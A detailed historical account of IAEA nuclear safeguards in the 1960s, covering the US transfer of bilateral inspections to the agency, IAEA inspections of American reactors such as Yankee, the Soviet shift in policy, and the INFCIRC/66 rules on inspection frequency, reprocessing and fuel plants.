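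James Ramey, the Joint Committee's executive director, rightly called this "quite a departure from the original concept of the IAEA". Eisenhower had proposed a bank of nuclear material, partly to avoid arguments over inspection, but Cleveland now described safeguards as the main reason for having an international agency. In *Negotiating Verification*, Roehrlich (2018) finds that safeguards also moved from the margins to the centre of nuclear diplomacy as a whole in the late 1950s and 1960s.

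The change made a transfer much easier to arrange, because only the inspectors would be different. The United States could keep its export business and political ties with each recipient, and recipients could keep a supplier they trusted. Haworth saw no great technical difference between inspecting fuel supplied through the IAEA and fuel supplied directly by the United States. He thought it was more important for IAEA safeguards to apply widely than for the IAEA to supply anything.

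The case for a transfer rested on large power reactors, but the IAEA's rules covered only reactors up to 100 thermal megawatts. Smyth and Haworth both told the hearing that extending the rules would be a political problem, not a technical one. Haworth called the greater amount of material at risk in a large reactor "just a quantitative difference". But the quantity did matter technically, because the same percentage error in measurement leaves more plutonium unaccounted for at a larger plant.

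### Cole's case against bilateral inspection

Sterling Cole, who had left the IAEA in 1961 and testified as a private citizen, wanted the government to go further than Smyth did. Cole had always understood the bilateral agreements to be a stopgap until an international authority could take over. He said he could think of nothing more harmful to the IAEA than for the United States to keep pursuing safeguards through them.

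He argued first that competition between suppliers would weaken inspections. Uranium producers were looking for customers everywhere and would press their governments to make inspections less burdensome. If one supplier assured a buyer that its inspections would be "very nominal", others would have to match it. Under a single international system, on which all governments had been able to comment, suppliers could not offer lighter inspections to win buyers.

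This was a stronger reason for all suppliers to transfer their inspections together than for the United States to do so alone. An American transfer would stop American officials from softening their own terms, but it could not stop another country from selling uranium without inspection, the danger the Smyth committee had described. It might even give customers who disliked IAEA inspectors more reason to buy elsewhere.

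Cole's second argument was that bilateral inspection offered no good remedy for a violation. If American inspectors found that a country had diverted material from a large reactor, the United States could stop helping the country and publish the findings, but it would be too late to prevent the diversion. "We don't send our armies over there to take over the reactor," Cole said. The IAEA, by contrast, had a prescribed route to the UN Security Council and, for legal disputes, to the World Court.

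Cole understated what the United States could do, since the standard agreement also let it demand its materials and equipment back. He was right that a government set on making weapons could ignore the demand. But the IAEA had no army to compel such a government, and the Soviet Union, which still opposed IAEA safeguards, could veto any action by the Security Council. When Holifield asked whether the United States could itself take a complaint to the United Nations, Cole assumed that it could, though not nearly as quickly. Holifield suggested a more modest advantage of international inspectors, which these objections don't affect: their findings would be more objective because they would not be a party to the deal.

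Cole also worried about precedent. The US government was then discussing a power reactor with India, a friendly country that had voted against the IAEA's rules. Cole found an exception for India tempting, but he thought that once the United States had made one, it could not refuse others without causing offence. He wanted the government to settle its policy before it made any exceptions.

### Objections at the hearing

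Holifield said that many governments chose bilateral agreements because they found them more advantageous, and that it was hard to steer those governments towards the IAEA. Smyth agreed, and Haworth said that many countries had greater confidence in the bilateral channel. In Vienna, however, foreign officials had told Cole that they would personally rather deal with Washington, which they found efficient, quick and generous, but that becoming beholden to one government was politically unwise at home, so they would prefer the IAEA.

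These accounts conflict less than they seem to. They mix up who provided the supplies with who did the inspecting, and a government could reasonably want American fuel and international inspection. Cleveland's third-party scheme offered both, but it did little for a government that disliked being inspected by anyone.

Smyth said he had never understood that dislike. He argued that a prudent manager of a nuclear plant would occasionally call in outsiders to check the records and the flow of material, so the only real objection to international inspection was psychological and political. But he had just heard an American version of it from Representative Craig Hosmer. Under the cooperation agreements, spent fuel often came back to the United States for reprocessing. If IAEA inspectors followed it, they would enter plants that also processed material for American weapons. Hosmer asked how the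 government could avoid this, and whether a country that led the world in peaceful nuclear energy should not be exempt from suspicion.

Smyth replied that the exemption would be logical but that governments did not always decide such things by logic. He called the plants "a real difficulty" and one reason for the words "wherever practical". He expected the difficulty to end as companies built purely civil reprocessing plants. But the IAEA's 1961 rules already pointed to a solution, which the negotiators of the first transfer used. According to the text in "The World and Japan" Database, the United States promised not to put plutonium from safeguarded Japanese reactors to military use. When such plutonium arrived, the United States could place an equal amount of other nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, and inspectors would go only where the substitute was. Up to one kilogram of plutonium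 could be at an uninspected plant without a substitute.

Cost was one argument for the transfer. David Toll, the Joint Committee's counsel, pointed out that the United States paid its own inspectors under the bilateral agreements, whereas the IAEA's staff seemed to think that the IAEA should pay for inspections it took over. Cole could not remember whether anyone had settled the question before he left. Under the agreement with Japan, the IAEA would pay its inspectors' expenses. The United States would still cover part of any cost to the IAEA, because it paid about 32 per cent of the agency's regular budget.

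### Persuasion or compulsion

Toll also raised the question that occupied the Kennedy administration for the rest of the year: if the United States left the choice to each recipient, wouldn't most keep bilateral inspection and so undercut the IAEA? Cleveland said the United States had no thought of leaving the choice to the recipient. It could attach any conditions it liked to its help, and the recipient could look elsewhere.

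Between 1961 and 1963, State Department and AEC officials argued over whether to persuade recipients to accept IAEA inspection or to use stronger means. The United States could apply pressure mainly through supply, by refusing to sign or renew an agreement, or to deliver more fuel, until the recipient agreed to a transfer.

In the public testimony, Cole wanted a fixed rule without exceptions. He also wanted to give governments a financial incentive to go through the IAEA, and thought a relatively small public subsidy would be enough to encourage reactor projects under the agency. Haworth, speaking for the AEC, referred to the "voluntary application" of IAEA safeguards to bilateral supplies. Cleveland wanted different formulas for different countries. Smyth, who had chosen the words "wherever practical" with care, thought officials should review the whole history of relations with a country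 before deciding whether it could do without a bilateral arrangement.

Requiring recipients to accept IAEA inspection would have been consistent, and it would have worked best early, while they had few reactors and the United States had few rival suppliers. But the uranium glut had already reduced American leverage, and many recipient governments had misgivings about the IAEA's system. A country that refused might end up with reactors under no inspection at all, a worse outcome than leaving them under American inspection.

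In November 1962 the government was still undecided. On 5 November the AEC informed the Joint Committee that it could not yet tell India what part the IAEA would play in a cooperation agreement. By the middle of the month the State Department was considering a proposed decision, and Smyth sent his views on the policy to Cleveland, to Seaborg at the AEC and to Ragnar Rollefson, the department's director of scientific affairs. Seaborg wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk on 21 December. On 16 January 1963 Cleveland and Rollefson submitted the policy to Alexis Johnson, a deputy under secretary of state, for action.

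The administration made it policy to transfer its inspections to the IAEA and, as a general rule, to rely on persuasion to do so. The agreements' expiry dates gave persuasion more force. Argentina's agreement ran for only two years, and a government that wanted more fuel would have to discuss the transfer with Washington again. Gorove later expected further transfers as agreements came up for renewal, with the United States throwing "its full weight of persuasion" behind them.

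### The first agreement

The United States had started on its first case before the policy was in place. At the August hearing, Algie Wells, who directed the AEC's international division, said the government had already given the IAEA its ideas for a three-party arrangement with Japan, and that the IAEA was studying them.

Japan was an easy place to begin, because it already had IAEA safeguards on JRR-3 and had been negotiating a transfer since at least 1960. Its agreement therefore showed that the legal form worked, but gave little evidence of how a reluctant government would respond to persuasion.

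Sigvard Eklund, Cole's successor as Director General, signed the agreement in Vienna on 23 September 1963 with Fujio Uchida for Japan and Smyth for the United States. It took effect on 1 November and was to last four years, but any of the three parties could end it sooner on six months' notice. The United States suspended its own rights to inspect the American supplies while the IAEA inspected them.

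## IAEA inspection of reactors in the United States, 1962–1980

In June 1962, more than a year before Japan signed the first transfer agreement, the United States opened four of its own reactors to IAEA inspectors, though no treaty required it to. The country was known to be making nuclear weapons, but the inspections could not show this because the plutonium came from military reactors that stayed closed to the inspectors.

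The IAEA had few reactors to test its new inspection rules on. In its preamble, the agreement that opened American reactors to inspection calls them a "field laboratory" for the safeguards programme (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards*, 1962). Seaborg told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1965 that the government wanted to test the system and give the staff practice. The government also wanted to show that it thought safeguards were reasonable. India and others had called the rules discriminatory, and Smyth told the committee that the open reactors expressed an American belief that inspection did not intrude on national sovereignty.

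### The first four reactors

Eklund and Cleveland signed the agreement in Washington on 30 March 1962, and it took effect on 1 June. The AEC owned all four reactors, and all were under the IAEA's 100-megawatt limit. Two were research reactors at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, both using 90 per cent enriched uranium. The smaller one, built for medical research, produced 3 thermal megawatts, the size at which the exemption for small reactors ended. The third, the Experimental Boiling Water Reactor, was at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The city of Piqua, Ohio, operated the fourth, a small power reactor cooled by an organic liquid instead of water.

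The agreement limited how often inspectors could make routine visits to three of the reactors but let them visit the Brookhaven graphite reactor at any time. The table compares these terms with the inspections the IAEA had made by 11 May 1965, as reported in a letter from the AEC to the Joint Committee. It also includes the Yankee power station, which the United States added in 1964.

| Reactor | Thermal megawatts | Routine visits allowed at first | Inspections by May 1965 |
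|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven graphite | 20 | At any time | 7 |
| Brookhaven medical | 3 | 2 a year | 5 |
| Experimental Boiling Water (1962–63 only) | 40 | 4 a year | 3 |
| Piqua | 45.5 | 2 a year | 5 |
| Yankee (from August 1964) | 600 | At any time | 3 |

At the three reactors where visits were limited, the inspectors made nearly all the visits allowed. Kratzer, the AEC's international director, told the committee that the IAEA had by then inspected twenty-odd plants in about eleven countries, so its staff got a good part of their early experience at American reactors.

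The United States promised not to use the four reactors, or any plutonium they made, for military purposes while the agreement lasted. The promise lasted one year for the Argonne reactor and two years for the others. Basic research did not count as military, regardless of who funded it, as long as the results could be published. The agreement defined each site precisely. The Brookhaven site excluded the laboratory building next to the graphite reactor, and the Piqua boundary ran from one iron spike to the next. Inspectors therefore had access to the reactors but not to the national laboratories around them.

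### Surprise inspections at Yankee

The IAEA could learn little from these reactors about inspecting large power plants, the main reason for having safeguards. The Board of Governors approved rules for reactors above 100 megawatts in February 1964, and the United States then offered the Yankee plant in Rowe, Massachusetts, for inspection. Yankee produced more than 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about sixteen bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. It also belonged to a private company, Yankee Atomic Electric, so the IAEA could see how inspection affected a business that had to sell electricity.

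Smyth and Eklund signed the new agreement in Vienna on 15 June 1964. It covered Yankee, Piqua and the two Brookhaven reactors for five years, although either side could leave on six months' notice. The terms, in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Agency Safeguards* (1964), gave inspectors more freedom than the ordinary rules, which entitled a state to at least a week's notice of a routine visit. Inspectors could arrive without notice at a plant where they had access at all times, and the IAEA could station inspectors in the United States permanently. If the two sides disagreed about how much plutonium a reactor had made, the IAEA's figure stood until they settled the matter.

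The IAEA inspected Yankee three times between August 1964 and April 1965. Seaborg said that two of the visits came without warning to the government or the plant's managers. Smyth later qualified this, saying that the February visit was "not quite as much of a surprise" as the one in April, when a single Argentine inspector turned up at the plant one morning. The managers told the AEC, which could have sent someone to accompany him but chose not to. AEC staff had usually gone along on other visits, partly to pick up ideas for their own inspections.

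William Webster, who headed the company, suggested the unannounced visits. The AEC commissioner John Palfrey mentioned this when Representative Hosmer asked about the frequency of the inspections, and Hosmer took it to mean that the managers did not find them a burden. The AEC's figure of three visits to Yankee is more reliable than the eight Senator Gore gave in a speech in June 1965, because it comes from an itemised count and matches the dates Hosmer gave in July.

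The inspectors also put seals on the reactor, which American inspectors had not done on the visits abroad that the AEC described. Operators must shut down a reactor like Yankee and remove the lid of its pressure vessel to reach the fuel. A seal across the closure shows whether anyone has opened the vessel since the last visit. This was useful at a plant of Yankee's size because an intact seal indicates that the fuel is still inside, even if the estimate of its plutonium is uncertain.

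In April 1965 the IAEA had eleven inspectors, one each from Argentina, Australia, Britain, Burma, Hungary, Japan, Pakistan, the Soviet Union, Sweden, the United States and Yugoslavia. By July it had fourteen, after adding one more each from Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. It usually sent a team for a first inspection and sometimes sent one person for a later check. Smyth said the agency tried to choose inspectors whom the host country would regard as neutral. AEC staff cited the nationalities of the inspectors sent to the United States as an example for other governments. They said a state could object to an inspector from a hostile country but should not expect inspectors only from its closest allies.

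Yankee's main weakness as a test was that nobody there had any reason to cheat. AEC staff had written that international safeguards must be able to cope with a government that diverts material with the help of the plant's managers and workers, but Yankee's managers were suggesting ways to make inspection stricter. The visits gave the inspectors experience of a large plant and could show that seals and surprise inspections were practical at a working power station, but not how well these methods would work against falsified records or an obstructive host.

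The American promise was also easy to withdraw. It applied only during the agreement, so the United States could have given six months' notice and then used Yankee's plutonium for military purposes. It had little reason to do so, since it had military reactors for making plutonium. A recipient of American fuel, by contrast, would have to return the material if its cooperation agreement ended.

### Bates's complaint and the British response

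At the hearing on 29 April 1965, Representative William Bates of Massachusetts, where the Yankee reactor was located, asked which other countries had volunteered their reactors. Kratzer answered that none had. The United States had asked several, and he expected some, though not all, to agree. Bates said, "I like a little quid pro quo." If the United States opened its plants, he wanted other countries to open theirs too.

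Bates had a point, particularly about the Soviet Union. When the United States offered Yankee, it suggested that the Soviet government put one of its reactors under inspection too. The Soviet government declined, and the IAEA had still made no inspections in the Soviet bloc. In July, Senator Henry Jackson asked how the Soviet Union explained refusing to open even a small reactor when it wanted to appear cooperative. Smyth said he had heard no complete explanation, only that it was "very difficult for us". He added that the British had said the same for a while.

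The British government changed its position seven weeks after Bates's complaint. On 16 June 1965 Lord Chalfont, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords that the government would negotiate IAEA safeguards for Bradwell, a civil nuclear power station in Essex (Hansard 1965). He hoped that other countries would take similar steps. Smyth told Congress in July that Britain had "just put" Bradwell under inspection, but Britain and the IAEA did not sign an agreement until June 1966, and it took effect that September.

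Bradwell was a bigger concession than Yankee. According to the IAEA's *More Important Safeguards Developments*, Bradwell's two reactors produced 538 thermal megawatts each and at full load made about a kilogram of plutonium a day, roughly three times as much as Yankee. Each reactor held 20,000 fuel elements. Reactors of this type could also change fuel while running, so inspectors could not rely on a seal over a closed vessel as they did at Yankee. Britain's representative said the station would give the inspectors essential experience, and that his government believed giving them access at all times was compatible with running it efficiently.

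In June 1965 American officials proposed that Britain allow IAEA safeguards on everything the two countries exchanged under their civil cooperation agreement. The British called this a very difficult question, and in December they were still offering to send experts to discuss it.

Canada, which had no nuclear weapons, opened some of its plants to the IAEA through its cooperation agreement with Japan. The agreement had allowed each country to inspect the other, and in June 1966 the two governments transferred both sets of inspections to the IAEA. But the other nuclear powers did not follow Britain. In March 1967 a Foreign Office minister was still saying that he hoped Bradwell would "serve as an example" (Hansard, 1967).

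The American gesture had therefore achieved one partial success in getting other nuclear powers to open their reactors. It may have had more influence on the countries the United States wanted inspected. Smyth told Congress in July 1965 that members of the IAEA's Board had stopped raising many of their old objections to safeguards, partly because a large American reactor was being inspected. He advocated the policy, however, and the Soviet Union had dropped its opposition to safeguards in the meantime, which probably mattered more. Still, when a government called inspection humiliating or disruptive, American negotiators could now point to a commercial power station in Massachusetts that was under IAEA inspection.

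### Johnson's offer

Inspecting a few sample reactors in the United States was no longer enough once governments began to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty would require countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, but it would not require this of countries with weapons. In 1967 Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected, mainly on commercial grounds, according to the history in the US State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy*. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets, while American and British competitors would face neither problem.

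By the end of 1967 this had become a serious obstacle to the treaty. On 2 December President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all nuclear activities in the United States, "excluding only those with direct national security significance", once safeguards under the treaty took effect. He said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself (also quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2013). This was not quite true, since other countries would have to put all their nuclear material under safeguards and the United States would not. But the offer addressed the commercial complaint, because a reactor builder in West Germany or Japan would know that inspectors could apply the same procedures to its American rivals.

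Britain made a similar offer two days later. According to the State Department's history, the two offers were instrumental in winning over the main industrial countries, and West Germany and Japan publicly stressed their importance. The department had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but West Germany and Japan had raised the objection themselves, so their statements give it some support.

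Inspecting every plant covered by the offers would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, because the United States and Britain had as many eligible plants as all the countries without nuclear weapons put together. Most of the extra money would have gone on looking for diversion in two countries that were allowed to make nuclear weapons. A committee of nearly fifty governments took up the question after the treaty entered into force in 1970. Australia proposed full inspections only at plants that had advanced designs or mattered to international competition, and Italy, Japan and West Germany agreed.

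### The agreement of 1980

The United States and the IAEA signed an agreement to carry out the offer on 18 November 1977. The Senate approved it unanimously in July 1980, and it entered into force on 9 December, thirteen years after Johnson's speech. In the meantime, the two parties had extended the 1964 agreement by an exchange of letters, which the University of Oregon lists as *Agreement Extending The Agreement Of June 15, 1964*.

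Under the new agreement, the United States alone draws up a list of plants that have no direct national security significance. The IAEA chooses which of them to inspect, using the same procedures as in countries without nuclear weapons. It can also require other plants on the list to submit design information and accounting reports without routinely inspecting them.

The security exclusion continues to apply after a plant is on the list. The United States can remove the plant at any time, and in exceptional circumstances need not give advance notice, according to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It can also move nuclear material from an inspected plant to one outside the list. It must notify the IAEA first, but safeguards on the material end when it leaves. Britain's later agreement also allows withdrawals for national security reasons, although the government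 told Parliament in 1983 that it had never withdrawn plutonium from the civil power stations in this way (Hansard 1983).

The 1980 agreement covered many more plants than the earlier ones but required less of the United States. In 1962 and 1964 the United States had promised not to use a few reactors or their plutonium for military purposes. Under the new agreement it opened more than 200 plants to inspection but made no promise about how it would use the material. Inspectors could establish only whether material had left a plant without the required notice. The new commitment was more durable, however, because it would last as long as the United States remained a party to the NPT, unless it and the IAEA failed to agree on changes that either thought necessary.

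In early 1981 the IAEA chose two commercial power reactors and one fuel factory from the list for full inspection. Until 1988 it replaced them with others about every two years. It had agreed to take account of the US government's duty to treat competing companies alike, and the rotation spread the burden of inspection among those companies. By the end of 1984 it had selected every commercial factory in the United States that made power reactor fuel, for inspection or for reporting alone.

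## The Soviet change of policy and the revised rules, 1961–1968

The Soviet Union opposed the IAEA's first inspection rules when the Board adopted them in January 1961. Four years later it joined the rest of the Board in approving rules that covered reactors of any size. Western governments had enough votes to pass the rules without Soviet help, but the rules bound a state only once it signed an agreement with the IAEA. Governments that did not want to sign had been able to count on Soviet support.

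### Three speeches in Vienna

Vasily Emelyanov, who spoke for the Soviet Union at each year's General Conference, asked in September 1961 why almost nobody wanted the uranium that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had offered through the IAEA. The agency had 5,140 kilograms of uranium-235 available, and in the previous year only Finland had asked for any. The Director General had appealed for cheaper material, but Emelyanov said price was not the problem. He compared safeguards to fetters and said that "even if they were free, no one would willingly agree to accept them", according to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Fifty-First Plenary Meeting* (1961).

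This did not explain the lack of orders well. Most countries were getting their uranium directly from the United States, under agreements that also allowed inspection. When a congressman asked in 1965 why countries still preferred this route, Smyth attributed it more to red tape than to cost, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's record.

Emelyanov was just as hostile in September 1962. According to the IAEA's *Official Record of the Sixty-Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1962), he called safeguards premature and "a monstrous bureaucratic arrangement". He said that scientists at Norway's NORA research reactor had to wait for the Board to meet before rearranging the fuel for an experiment. At an American congressional hearing the previous month, officials had described safeguards as the IAEA's most important work, and he cited this as evidence that the United States wanted to turn the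 agency into an instrument of control. He thought the inspection of four American reactors was senseless and that other members would have to help pay for it.

He spoke again on 26 September 1963, three days after the United States, Japan and the IAEA had signed the first transfer agreement in the same city. This time he criticised the agency's technical assistance, its research contracts and a plan to fund aid from compulsory contributions. Neither he nor the Romanian delegate who spoke after him mentioned safeguards. Egypt, which had a Soviet-supplied research reactor, objected to extending the safeguards rules to large reactors. Its delegate said this would create "a fictitious feeling of security" and asked the conference to put off the decision. The speeches are in the IAEA's *Official Record of the Seventy-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1963).

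Experts from eight countries, including the Soviet Union, prepared that extension in February 1963, but only a majority of them agreed on the text, according to the IAEA's bulletin. The Board approved it provisionally in June and finally in February 1964. Smyth told Congress that nobody voted against it. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* also says this, but dates the Board's decision to February 1963, when only the experts had met. The Soviet government therefore seems to have stopped opposing the system between September 1962 and September 1963.

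### Why the policy changed

Emelyanov gave no reason for his silence, so any explanation has to rest on dates and on what else he said.

Better relations with the United States best explain the timing of the Soviet change. In May 1963 the two governments signed an agreement in Moscow on exchanges of nuclear scientists, and Seaborg led an American delegation there. On 10 June President Kennedy announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would meet in Moscow to discuss a ban on nuclear tests. On 5 August the three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty came too late to explain the Board's decision in June, but relations had begun to improve by then. Emelyanov opened his 1963 speech by praising the treaty, which he said had created "a more propitious atmosphere" for the IAEA's work.

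The test ban also weakened his old argument against safeguards. In 1961 he had said that a separate test ban would only breed "dangerous illusions" while the arms race continued, and that IAEA safeguards would become unnecessary once the great powers disarmed. He wanted general disarmament before partial measures like these. Once the Soviet Union had accepted a partial test ban, it was harder to reject partial safeguards on principle.

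Fear of a West German bomb gave the Soviet Union a motive to support safeguards, but it does not explain when Soviet policy changed. Emelyanov called a rearmed West Germany "the spearhead for unleashing a new world war" in 1961, when he was attacking safeguards, and did not mention the country in 1963. The same fear could also explain Soviet hostility, as Fischer argues in the case of Euratom. It could explain Soviet support only if officials in Moscow had begun to hope that a stronger IAEA would one day inspect West Germany.

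The break with China is another possible cause. The Soviet Union had helped China set up a nuclear research centre before the two countries became rivals. Emelyanov's speeches reflect the change. In 1961 he protested that the People's Republic was shut out of the IAEA, in 1962 he listed it among the countries with successful Soviet-assisted centres, and in 1963 he left it out. The Soviet government might well have concluded from this experience that nuclear supplies should come with conditions. But it did not apply that lesson to its other partners. It was still building nuclear centres in Ghana, Indonesia and North Korea, and the Soviet bloc remained closed to IAEA inspectors.

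Soviet officials could also be confident that the rules would not bring inspectors to their own plants. Smyth confirmed in 1965 that no reactor in the Soviet bloc used material from the IAEA, and the agency could inspect other plants only on request. The Soviet Union therefore gave up very little by supporting safeguards, which made the change of policy easy. But this had been equally true in 1961, so it does not explain what prompted the change.

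Most likely, the Soviet Union already had reasons to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and the thaw of 1963 made it possible to act on them in an organisation that the United States dominated. Fischer suggests that India may have dropped its resistance and not objected to the extension because Canada and the United States were selling it power reactors that were too large for the 1961 rules to cover.

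### The 1964 extension and the review

The extension was a short addendum to the 1961 rules, but it closed two gaps for large reactors. Safeguards now continued beyond the first generation of plutonium. The addendum also dealt more strictly with a state that put safeguarded fuel into a large reactor of its own. Instead of asking whether the fuel had doubled the reactor's power, the IAEA would calculate a ratio:

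safeguarded share = fissionable isotopes in the safeguarded fuel ÷ all fissionable isotopes in the reactor

If the share was above 0.3, safeguards applied to all the plutonium the reactor made. Below that, they applied to the same share of the plutonium, so a share of 0.2 would put a fifth of it under safeguards.

Many governments found the rules hard to follow and wanted the whole system rewritten. Finland, which had received its reactor fuel through the IAEA, told the 1963 conference that inspections there had caused no difficulty. Its delegate, Laurila, credited the inspectors' good sense and said this did not prove the rules themselves were sound.

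In February 1964 the Board set up a working group to review the safeguards rules. Twenty-three countries took part, and at least 20 usually attended. Smyth told Congress that there had been some political debate, but that it was generally reasonable and the group had solved some rather difficult problems. On 25 February 1965 the Board provisionally approved the group's text without opposition. The General Conference took note of it on 28 September, and the Board put it into effect the same day. The text is titled *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965)* and is usually known as INFCIRC/66.

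Charles Thomas, who was in charge of atomic energy affairs at the State Department, told Congress that this was fundamentally the old system with the ambiguities removed. Earlier agreements stayed under the old rules unless all the states involved asked to change. The Board later added two annexes, and the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965, as Provisionally Extended in 1966 and 1968)* (1968) lists the successive versions:

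| Document | Board approval | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/26 | January 1961 | Rules for reactors below 100 thermal megawatts |
| INFCIRC/26/Add.1 | February 1964 | Larger reactors |
| INFCIRC/66 | September 1965 | Revised rules for reactors of any size |
| INFCIRC/66/Rev.1 | 1966 | Reprocessing plants |
| INFCIRC/66/Rev.2 | June 1968 | Conversion and fuel fabrication plants |

### What came under safeguards

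In *Safeguards* (1965), the text sent to the General Conference, the IAEA's Board kept the Statute's three grounds for safeguards: supply by the IAEA, a request by all the parties to a supply arrangement, or a state's offer of its own plants. Safeguards covered the nuclear material that the state had received or volunteered, whatever it produced from that material, and any nuclear material it used or processed in a safeguarded plant. A country that accepted safeguards on an American reactor therefore had to accept them on any of its own uranium that it used as fuel there.

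A state could ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts, up to a total of 10 tonnes of natural uranium and 1 kilogram of plutonium or enriched uranium. The kilogram limit was stricter than it looks, because the rules counted enriched uranium in two different ways. To decide how often to inspect, the IAEA kept the 1961 measure based on the square of the enrichment, now called "effective kilograms". For exemptions, it counted partly enriched uranium at up to five times as much:

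- **20 per cent enrichment or more:** weight × enrichment
- **Below 20 per cent:** weight × 5 × enrichment²

At 20 per cent enrichment, the American fuel in Indonesia would have counted as 3 kilograms towards the exemption limit, although as only 0.6 effective kilograms. Indonesia would therefore have had to report on the fuel but would not have received routine visits.

### How safeguards followed material and ended

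Like the American agreements, INFCIRC/66 extended safeguards to later generations of plutonium. Safeguarded material could normally leave a country only if the IAEA was satisfied that the material was returning to its original supplier or going somewhere the agency could continue to inspect it. Material that had not come through an IAEA project could also go to a country with a similar safeguards system that the IAEA accepted, which made transfers to Euratom countries possible.

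Safeguards on material ended when it went back to the supplier, provided any plutonium made in it had been dealt with separately. They also ended when the IAEA found that the material had been used up or was too diluted for any nuclear use. Alternatively, a state could end them by substituting other material of the same element, with at least as much fissionable content and at a similar or higher concentration.

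A state could also substitute material temporarily. It could send spent fuel to an uninspected reprocessing plant for up to six months if, in the meantime, it placed under safeguards highly enriched uranium containing as much uranium-235 by weight as the fuel contained plutonium. As in the agreement with Japan, this kept inspectors out of plants that also did military work.

A more serious weakness was that safeguards could lapse when the agreement behind them expired. INFCIRC/66 described it only as "desirable" for an agreement to keep plutonium under safeguards after that date. Unless the agreement required this or the supplier had rights of its own, a state could keep plutonium from a formerly inspected reactor with no further duty to let anyone inspect it.

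### Inspecting a large reactor

The limit on routine inspections of a reactor depended on the largest of three quantities: the nuclear material in it, the amount that passed through it in a year, and the most it could produce in a year. The 1961 table had ended at six visits a year. The new one continued its steps up to twelve visits a year for 55 to 60 effective kilograms. Above 60, inspectors had a right of access at all times.

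Take a reactor like Yankee, with a heat output of 600 megawatts. Suppose that it holds 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.4 per cent, receives 10 tonnes of new fuel a year and makes 100 kilograms of plutonium a year. The three amounts are then:

- **Fuel in the reactor:** 20,000 kg × 0.034² ≈ 23 effective kilograms
- **Fuel loaded in a year:** 10,000 kg × 0.034² ≈ 12 effective kilograms
- **Plutonium made in a year:** 100 effective kilograms

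Based on the fuel alone, the rules would allow only five visits a year. The plutonium would put the reactor well above the 60-kilogram threshold, so inspectors could come at any time. Even monthly visits would have been too few, because the reactor would make more than 8 kilograms of plutonium between visits, more than enough for a bomb.

At Yankee's rate of production, a reactor reaches the 60-kilogram mark at about 360 thermal megawatts. A natural-uranium reactor that makes 26 kilograms a year per 100 megawatts reaches it at about 230 megawatts. Each reactor at Bradwell in England, at 538 megawatts, was well above both figures.

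The right of access at all times also let the IAEA inspect without the usual week's notice, as far as effective safeguards required. But it had to agree the procedures with the state, so a reluctant government could still bargain over what a surprise inspection would involve.

The figures in the table were maximums, and the IAEA had to keep inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. It still did not have to give more than 24 hours' notice of special inspections.

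### Choosing inspectors and protecting secrets

INFCIRC/66 left the 1961 procedure for choosing inspectors in place. The Director General had to send the state each candidate's name, nationality, grade and qualifications, and the state had 30 days to accept or refuse, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Inspectorate* (1961). If it refused, the Director General had to propose someone else.

A formal refusal could be awkward for the state too. At the 1965 hearing, Representative Melvin Price mentioned Israeli press reports that Israel feared hostile IAEA officials would try to embarrass it by proposing one inspector after another whom it would have to reject. Smyth replied that the agency sounded out governments informally first, so a formal objection should never arise. Thomas said that the revised rules explicitly required consultation before the IAEA assigned inspectors. He overstated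 the change, because the 1961 document already required such consultation if a state asked for it. INFCIRC/66 added only a general duty to consult on how to apply the rules.

At the plant, inspectors could audit records, take samples and check instruments, but they could not operate equipment or give orders to the staff. The IAEA had to inform the state of the results, and a state that disagreed could send its own report to the Board.

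Many governments worried that inspectors would pass commercial secrets to competitors. The IAEA therefore had to limit its requests for design information to the minimum it needed. Its staff could not reveal what they learned on inspections, except to colleagues who needed it for their safeguards work. The agency could give the Board only as much specific information as its safeguards duties required. It could publish summary lists of safeguarded items if the Board agreed, but publishing anything more also required the consent of every state directly concerned.

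These limits applied to the supplier as well. When Price asked whether the United States would get a complete report on inspections in Israel, Thomas said, "That is not the intention." The American representative would see only what the whole Board saw. The United States gave up the detailed reports it had received from its own inspectors when it transferred inspections to the IAEA. Confidentiality made the IAEA more acceptable to recipients but left the supplier less able to judge whether the agency was inspecting well. Smyth and Thomas both stressed that confidentiality would not protect a violator, since the IAEA would have to report any breach to the Board in detail.

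### Reprocessing and fuel plants

The main rules for inspection frequency in INFCIRC/66 were written for reactors. Plutonium is much easier to divert once a reprocessing plant has separated it from the spent fuel, so the 1966 annex gave inspectors access at all times to any plant that processed more than 5 effective kilograms a year, a twelfth of the threshold for reactors. Smaller plants could receive two routine inspections a year. Above 60 kilograms, the IAEA would normally inspect continuously. Every plant had to report monthly.

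Many reprocessing plants handled fuel from several sources, only some of it under safeguards. In a plant that was not itself under safeguards, the IAEA could agree to limit its inspectors to the fuel store until safeguarded fuel moved into the rest of the plant. The operators then had to measure that fuel separately if they could. Otherwise, safeguards applied to everything processed in the same run, and the state and the IAEA agreed afterwards which part of the output would stay under safeguards.

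In June 1968 the Board approved similar rules for conversion plants, which change the chemical or physical form of nuclear material, and for fabrication plants, which make it into fuel (IAEA (1969)). The thresholds of 5 and 60 effective kilograms applied here too, either to the plant's stock or to the amount it received in a year. These plants could mix safeguarded material with other material, so the state had to notify the IAEA before any blending. The annex set out how much of the mixture would remain under safeguards, so that a state could not free enriched uranium from inspection simply by diluting it. States also had to recover safeguarded material from scrap and waste as far as practicable.

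### What the rules still missed

INFCIRC/66 included enrichment plants among the main types of nuclear plant, but by 1968 the Board had not added an annex with special procedures for inspecting them.

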